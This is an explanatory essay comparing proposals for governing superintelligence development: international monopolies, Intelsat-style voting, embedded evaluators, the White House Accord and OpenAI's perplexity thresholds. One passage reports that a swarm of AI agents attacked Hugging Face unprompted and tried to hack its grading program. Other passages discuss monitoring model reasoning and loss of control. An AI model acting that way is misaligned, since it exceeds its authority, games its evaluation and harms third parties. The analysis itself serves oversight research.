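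Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Better algorithms will let people train dangerous models with less computing power, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. Concentrating safety research in one place could slow it, because many independent groups would probably make faster progress. A network of up to ten laboratories would help, but would weaken security and control somewhat. They also set aside whether their proposal is politically feasible.

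Broad membership also conflicts with security. One paper proposes inviting all countries to join the ban but admitting only a vetted few to the most advanced research. Most members would then get benefits and safety but know little about the laboratory's work. Miotti and Wasil (2023) say in *Taking control* that MAGIC would put powerful AI under "democratic oversight", and that work would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. But neither paper gives a voting rule, so it is hard to tell whether a small member could influence decisions.

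MAGIC would also be a joint project but not an open one. Its staff would work in separate compartments, on machines without an internet connection. They would be subject to lifestyle monitoring and to confidentiality agreements backed by the threat of prison. Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict even safety results. For example, if the laboratory found a way to get the abilities of a large model from a small one, anyone who applied the technique to the largest models might make them far more capable. If the project had inspectors, the public would therefore have to trust them.

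### A body under the United Nations

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes the voting rules that MAGIC lacks. The IAIGO would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI work, run an international research programme and share out the benefits. It would have a General Assembly, an Executive Council, a scientific board and a commission on ethics and equity.

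Each country's votes in the Assembly would depend on its tier:

- countries with advanced AI would get 100 votes each, plus more for their technical contributions;
- a middle tier would get 50 each, plus more for population;
- all the others would get 25 each.

Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the total, and no country or coalition could use more than 40 per cent. A citizens' forum could advise but not vote.

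The 40 per cent cap can only work if somebody can tell a bloc from a group of states that happen to agree, because a winning majority of two-thirds is itself a coalition. Governments would have good reason to hide their alliances.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because Christoph relies on the UN Security Council to back action against states that break the rules. The United States and China, the two states most likely to build AGI on their own, are permanent members and can veto any such action. His timetable is also slow, with full operation after five to seven years. His computing threshold of 1,000 petaflop-days, or roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP, is too low. It is less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit and would cover many ordinary models.

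Its wide membership would still let the organisation claim to speak for the world, which a group of rich countries could not do. A state that had voted on the rules would have less reason to denounce them as an American or Chinese scheme.

### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers it as a complement to models such as CERN, because Intelsat's members shared a technology with large commercial and strategic value.

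The United States could have built a satellite communications network by itself. It led the field, and COMSAT, the company Congress created in 1962 to build it, easily raised $200 million from investors. But the Kennedy administration wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the eyes of developing countries, and imposing a network on other countries would have undermined that. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its planned system, which would have served mainly rich countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to build one jointly.

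Members put up the capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to all inventions and technical data. They could own and run the ground stations on their territory. COMSAT managed the system and contracted out the engineering. Firms in member countries could expect contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their price and quality were competitive.

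Negotiators based votes on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which helped give the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

The United States could therefore block anything, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent together, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, dropped to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

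Intelsat broadly met its aims. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Many developing countries joined, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, while a Soviet rival founded in 1971 stayed small.

To get this quick start, the Americans had promised to renegotiate. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, their vote was capped at 40 per cent however much they used the system, COMSAT began to hand over management, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate networks. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away much of Intelsat's business. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, which was privatised in 2001.

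This history shows that a dominant state will sometimes share control of a valuable technology when it expects to gain from doing so, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would share superintelligence. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so Washington gave up future votes it would probably have lost anyway. A state that expected AI to extend its lead would have no such reason. Forethought also notes that AGI would have far greater military uses, and that governments had developed much of the satellite technology themselves, whereas companies lead in AI. But the United States depends on its allies for chips and the machines that make them, which gives them more leverage than they had over satellites.

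### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's January 2026 plan adapts this model to a project that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which summarises the wider research, proposes that other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. MacAskill calls some of his details "almost certainly off-base" and offers them so that people have something definite to criticise.

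The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

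Equity in the project would determine both profits and votes:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Companies could own shares but not vote. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and half by population. To be in good standing, a country could not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Countries that met these conditions, even non-members, would receive part of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

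If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the equity from this reserve. The other founders' shares average 1.9 per cent, so New Zealand, with about five million people, might hold twice as much as India. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy more equity to get one.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill accepts because a large lead would let the project stop and start at the crucial points.

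Other developers in member countries could keep working below 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Above that, they would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that their models weren't gaining the ability to automate AI research. In a companion note, MacAskill argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and promoting useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would lose less from such a ban, though he is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones in practice.

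### How a vote would work

MacAskill counts deploying a new model as a major decision for the project's members, along with choosing the values that developers train into a model and releasing its weights. According to his summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority of votes.

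The table assumes that states have bought all the shares on offer, that every state's shares carry votes, and that the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts.

| In favour | Votes | Founders | If ordinary | If major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | passes | fails |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | 1 of 9 | passes | fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | passes | fails |
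| The same six, plus buyers with 6% | 67.4% | 6 of 9 | passes | passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | passes | passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | fails | fails |

Deploying the model requires the support of the United States and at least five other founders. If all nine founders agree, they exceed the required two-thirds by a third of a percentage point and need no other country's support. The rest of the world can therefore help one side when the founders disagree, but can't start or stop anything by itself.

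These results change if companies buy the 23 per cent. Their shares carry no votes, and if the count leaves them out, the United States holds 67.5 per cent of the remaining 77 points, which is more than two-thirds. The same is true at the outset, before any later buyers join. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only check on American power, but the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Read literally, the treaty could let the United States settle every major question alone. Adding a sentence would fix this, but much of the other members' influence would depend on it.

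### MacAskill's comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives. He expects it to limit any one country's power more than a project run by the United States alone would, and so to lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. He also thinks it would have more legitimacy and be more likely to share benefits formally. It might have a bigger lead too, because members would pool their resources. But he worries that more bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind, or to make a mistake that ends with AI taking control. Involving more countries could also make secrets harder to keep.

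The project would be more likely than regulated private companies to gain a monopoly, which would reduce racing, and governments would probably guard the technology better. But there would be less innovation and a greater danger that somebody abuses the concentrated power.

He thinks a UN project would have more legitimacy than his own and a better chance of including China. He still prefers a coalition of democracies because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and can't get stuck in the Security Council. But if China is outside the project, it might race against it or go to war.

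He tentatively concludes that an international project is the most desirable feasible option. His main hesitations are that nobody has governed anything quite like this before, that bureaucracy could make decisions worse, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. Forethought says it doesn't plan to pursue most of this research further.

Whether the project disperses or concentrates power depends on what would happen without it. Sharing control with eight allies disperses power if the United States would otherwise nationalise its AI companies, but concentrates it if several companies would otherwise compete under good laws.

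### Bureaucracy and leaks

Nine governments take longer to agree than one company does, and a slow project could lose its lead to someone outside the agreement. MacAskill would address this by deciding most questions by simple majority, which would in effect let the United States decide them. Intelsat seems to be weak evidence that a joint project can move quickly. Its first satellite flew eight months after the interim agreements, but COMSAT had ordered it before anyone signed them, and Intelsat took more than three years to replace those agreements with permanent ones.

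Delay isn't always a fault, since an international project is supposed to be able to wait. But a committee may be slow to stop as well as slow to start, and in an emergency being slow to stop is more dangerous.

A leak could end the monopoly overnight, since a thief who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the United States kept the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the atomic bomb, secret from 1942 to 1946, though about 130,000 people worked on it. This is a poor example because Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

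A better reply is that companies are vulnerable too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced attackers, such as foreign states, from stealing model weights. Government protection could therefore outweigh the extra risk from more members. MacAskill would also, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of them would have to act together to unlock the model. But once the model is running, whoever controls the building has a better chance of getting at it.

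A monopoly could also end without theft. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A joint project might gain some years to learn how to control such systems, but its members couldn't count on remaining the only developers.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection is that a project with a monopoly on superintelligence could rule everyone, including its members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers a global project as one way to end a ban, warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A companion note in the Forethought series considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

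MacAskill's main answer is that coalition partners will watch one another. Each government fears domination by the others, so each will demand checks before it joins. He adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and that the typical leader in a group of nine is less likely to want that than whichever single leader is in charge of a national project. His draft treaty would also let members forbid an AI loyal to one country or one person.

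This arrangement protects governments from each other, but gives people less protection from governments. Nine leaders who all benefited from automated surveillance would have little reason to restrain it. Most of the world's population would have no representative on the board, and the rest would depend on officials working largely in secret. A legislature or court with access to the project could help, but MacAskill's plan provides for neither.

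He also makes the arrangement temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. Intelsat's members also began with temporary terms, but they renegotiated while the United States still needed partners for ground stations and radio frequencies. If AGI made the leading state self-sufficient, its partners would have far less to offer in the second negotiation, so they would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI is developed.

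### Whether members could leave

The United States would have half the data centres on its territory, and probably the contracted companies and most of their staff. Once the project had built AGI, the United States could seize them and continue alone. MacAskill's safeguards against this are the divided weights, the other half of the computing power being abroad, and kill switches in every data centre that the leaders of all the founding countries could activate.

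He doesn't say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, any of the nine could halt the project during an unrelated quarrel. If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States. Requiring a few founders to act together would avoid both problems, but a government planning to break away would first look for a way to disconnect the switches.

A smaller member could leave more easily but would gain less. It would take some trained people and technical knowledge with it but lose access to chips and AI trade. The Netherlands is a partial exception because other members need its chip-making machines. Economic punishment would therefore deter most countries, but it would work least well against the one with the most to gain from leaving. Forethought's study of Intelsat lists as an unsolved question whether anyone could enforce commitments once a member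 had a decisive advantage.

MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, and that allies could press it to join by threatening to withhold equipment or close their markets. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close and that being left out means losing all power.

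### Safety features inside the project

A monopoly gives a project time to work on safety, but its leaders might not use that time well because they would still have budgets, careers and national prestige at stake. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed seven features for a centralised project. She had a US government project in mind and took no position on whether there should be one, but most of her ideas would also fit an international project.

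The first is to get bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, which leaves time to react. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could use a protected channel, in which someone else would present their complaint to keep them anonymous.

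The second is a set of rules for pausing. Both the leadership and the technical staff could call an emergency halt. The project would also stop by default at fixed checkpoints, and continue only if its developers made the case that the next stage was safe.

A board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a new model or give an existing one more freedom. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions legally binding. An international project would need a treaty to do the same, and its members would have to decide whether the board could overrule a government with 52 per cent of the votes. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

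Her remaining features look outward or ahead:

- a geopolitics division to follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power;
- a research programme on ways to verify international limits on AI;
- a plan for using AI to speed up research, with limits on how much authority AI systems may have.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep reassessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, and to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence is discouraging. That may be the hardest part to put into practice. An organisation whose only purpose is to build AGI would have to be able to conclude that it shouldn't, and governments that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars would not want to accept that conclusion. One advantage of an international project is that a member with less money or prestige at stake might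 be readier to object.

### What exists so far

The European Union has come closest to using the language of a joint project. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to replicate CERN's success. She announced €200 billion of investment connected with AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* describes a planned network of sites shared among member states and private partners.

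The plan is narrower than its name suggests. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, so Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might be left out. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has long promoted the idea, thinks the project needs countries from outside the EU to succeed. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the plans fall far short of CERN because data centres with several owners don't amount to a common laboratory. CERN's twelve founders signed a binding treaty because none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone.

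Switzerland has launched its own initiative, the International Computation and AI Network, which also uses the comparison with CERN. Neither effort gives a group of governments joint control over a frontier model, and neither would restrict other developers. No joint project at the frontier appears to have begun. Private companies still develop the leading models, and MAGIC, IAIGO and "Intelsat for AGI" remain proposals.

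An international monopoly would also face political opposition. The United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it opposed new international structures that could hold back innovation, and a monopoly would hold it back by design. Rendall and colleagues add that such a monopoly faces some of the obstacles that have long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946. They think joint safety research might succeed even if all more ambitious plans fail.

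Middle powers could start a joint project without the United States or China. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership would preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more influence over global rules, and that they could sell reliable AI to industries that don't trust the current suppliers. According to the Paris Peace Forum, however, all countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Such a project could make its members less dependent, but it would have no power to make the leading developers slow down.

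## Competing companies under common standards

The leading developers could also agree to slow down while each keeps its own laboratories, investors and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour versions of this. They want common limits on the most capable models and have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

### The case for several developers

When several companies compete, people who dislike one company's model can use another, and employees who object to their company's conduct can join a rival. No single board or cabinet controls the technology, so anyone who tries to misuse it faces opponents with comparable systems. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI similarly argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

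Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices push others to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one of them towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it calls the top is still far too low.

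Common rules would weaken the bad race by reducing how far a cautious developer falls behind its rivals. Suppose a developer that secretly skips an agreed safeguard gains an advantage worth G if it isn't caught and suffers a loss L if it is, and inspectors catch it with probability p. The developer should expect to lose by skipping the safeguard if pL > (1 − p)G. If the loss is three times the gain, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of violations. If there is no penalty for getting caught, inspection can't deter anyone.

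An independent judge would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. If each of the ten developers in the earlier example also had to convince an evaluator who makes the same mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead would fall from about 65 per cent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent, about the same as for a single developer. This assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the company's, which they won't be if the evaluator sees only what the company chooses to show.

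### OpenAI's promises of 2018 and 2023

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

No rival or government was a party to OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI alone would decide whether another project was close enough to AGI and shared its values, the conditions for OpenAI to stop competing with it. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. By November 2026, OpenAI was writing that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working together on standards.

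Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). To coordinate the leading efforts, they suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. They also expected the world to need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept the new agency's inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how developers deploy their systems.

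Companies could begin by voluntarily following the rules such an agency would probably set, and individual countries could then put them into law. Smaller companies and open-source projects would not need licences or audits as long as their models stayed below a significant threshold. Altman and his colleagues rejected a complete halt because it would require something like global surveillance and might fail anyway.

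They also wanted strong public oversight, with people around the world deciding democratically on the bounds for AI systems. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and said only that OpenAI would experiment with some. Nobody has created an inspectorate with the powers they described, and OpenAI's November 2026 statement doesn't mention one.

### Amodei's three steps

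For several years Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. He proposed regulating the most advanced models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

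Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down. Its title adapts that of a July 2026 text, *Pacing the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

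He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 they could. An extra year or two, if researchers used it for that work, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's;
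- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first was a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That reaction was predictable, because the plan would first unite China's competitors and Amodei combined it with a call for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

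Amodei told CBS that he was uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, and the second step would give elected governments a share in them. The governments' role grew between his two essays. In September, he proposed that companies coordinate and governments remove legal obstacles. In his November summary, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. He also outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing.

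### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has advanced furthest. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the risk that models pursue the wrong goals.

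METR has the highest of three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out as follows:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
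| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the first level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

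According to Infobae, Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The existing arrangement only partly meets these conditions. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. It also reports that each company chooses its own evaluators. An evaluator who wants the company to renew its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism.

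Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The architecture could matter a great deal, because it partly determines whether a model reasons in readable text or in hidden internal states, which in turn affects whether outsiders can follow what the model is doing. Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been entirely fulfilled in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

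Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other companies would follow. Bank examiners also represent a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can publish its findings, so the main penalty for Anthropic would be embarrassment.

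### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks before METR's arrangement became public, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise by the companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of the chip maker AMD attended but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). No other government signed, nor did any Chinese developer or group representing the public.

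IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and takes measures to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

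Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while using very different standards. Yearly visits from an auditor would apparently satisfy it, which is much less than Amodei's first step requires. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

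The signatories did accept that turning these steps into law might make sense later. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes beyond the Accord's third layer, but Anthropic had promised it before the Accord existed, so the arrangement is weak evidence that the Accord has changed anyone's behaviour.

### How OpenAI's capability thresholds would work

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains two principles for common standards. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the limit even for systems that share human goals perfectly, because people might not be able to control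 something far beyond their understanding.

Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had explained the mechanism a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Put together, the two texts suggest this sequence:

1. Developers agree on a way to measure capability that works for all of them.
2. They set a first limit on that measure and promise not to go past it.
3. They name in advance a concrete advance in understanding or monitoring AI that would allow them to continue.
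4. A developer that wants to continue shows that it has made this advance and has sufficient safeguards.
5. They set the next limit and repeat the process.

OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives each token that actually comes next the probability pᵢ, then over N tokens

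log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A lower log-perplexity is better. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's published scores are about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit meant to hold until researchers are ready for those abilities would therefore have to stop training before the score falls to 0.70, although neither text gives a number for the limit.

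OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects the dominant auditing methods to get worse as models improve. He gives a successor to these programs as an example of an advance that could justify continuing.

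He acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses. Companies test on different data, and OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their scores before comparing them. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability, so it could add more danger than the same improvement elsewhere on the scale.

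Perplexity's most serious weakness as a safety limit is that it measures only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training in step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving the score. A company that reached the limit could keep its promise while making its model more dangerous through later training. The other evaluations therefore matter, but OpenAI doesn't say what they should be. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR researcher who considers it much better than computing power alone, since companies keep learning to get more from the same chips.

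The first principle sets a limit relative to people, so it needs a measure other than perplexity. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even small language models of that time, so by perplexity AI passed humans years ago.

OpenAI doesn't name a judge either. Pachocki wants frontier developers to work out together how to evaluate models and challenge one another's arguments that a model is safe. The November statement concedes that interpreting the standards will take judgment. If one company claimed that its monitoring was good enough and a rival disagreed, neither text would provide a way to settle the dispute. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he doesn't propose a procedure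 for deciding.

Amodei's June plan could supply what is missing, because it includes an official or licensed tester and a government that can refuse approval. However, it mainly controls the release of finished models, whereas OpenAI's thresholds would limit training. This difference matters because a model can do harm during testing, before anyone asks permission to release it, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face did.

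### Bostrom's open global investment

All these plans leave ownership as it is. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes including more people by letting individuals, funds and governments anywhere buy shares in the private companies that build AGI. The companies would follow rules set by their host government and have stronger corporate governance than usual. Bostrom compares this model with AI versions of the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. He argues that it could be more inclusive than many realistic alternatives and easier to start soon, because it builds on existing laws and markets.

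Shares would spread the profits, at least to people with savings. They might also reduce the pressure to race a little, since an investor who owns part of every developer gains less when one overtakes another. A sovereign wealth fund could give a country without a frontier developer a reason to want the leading companies to succeed.

Shares are a poor way to give people a say. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, someone who invested $1,000 would own one part in 380 million. A government that wanted 1 per cent would need $3.8 billion, more than the annual budget of some poor states. Many people own shares only through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Shareholders mainly elect directors and don't normally vote on whether to train or release a model.

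Opening investment to everyone would give people a share of the proceeds but almost no influence over the risk, because even large shareholders may have little control. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The host government can overrule all of them, as the United States did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Foreign shareholders would have had no vote on that order. To give people more influence, a public body could hold shares on behalf of everyone equally, or companies could cap the votes of rich investors, but existing owners would have to accept losing power.

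### Rules written by the developers

In most of these plans, the companies that have to follow the rules also write them. They know the most about their own models, so whoever wrote the rules would have to consult them. But they also decide what counts as a sufficient safeguard, and each has billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

Mowshowitz doubts that even legal requirements would have much force. He finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports valuable, and often embarrassing for the companies, but thinks a company could easily game them if it wanted to. To comply with SB 53, a California transparency law, Anthropic wrote a document separate from its own safety policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will give the authorities one version and use another itself.

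Amodei largely accepts the objection. In passages of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He says any federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. He also wants voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is a fair reply if companies later support the law. Anthropic has published a legislative proposal, which is more than OpenAI's November statement offers.

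### Incumbents and competition law

Common standards could also protect today's leading companies, because a company with tens of billions in revenue can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. Amodei points out that SB 53 and a similar law in New York apply many of their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. For instance, large customers might demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

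A limit on capability would have a more mixed effect, because slower companies could catch up while the leaders waited at the threshold, and more companies might end up competing at the top. A limit on the rate of progress would keep the gaps between companies much as they are if it applied to everyone equally. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed both kinds of limit without saying which they would choose if the two conflicted.

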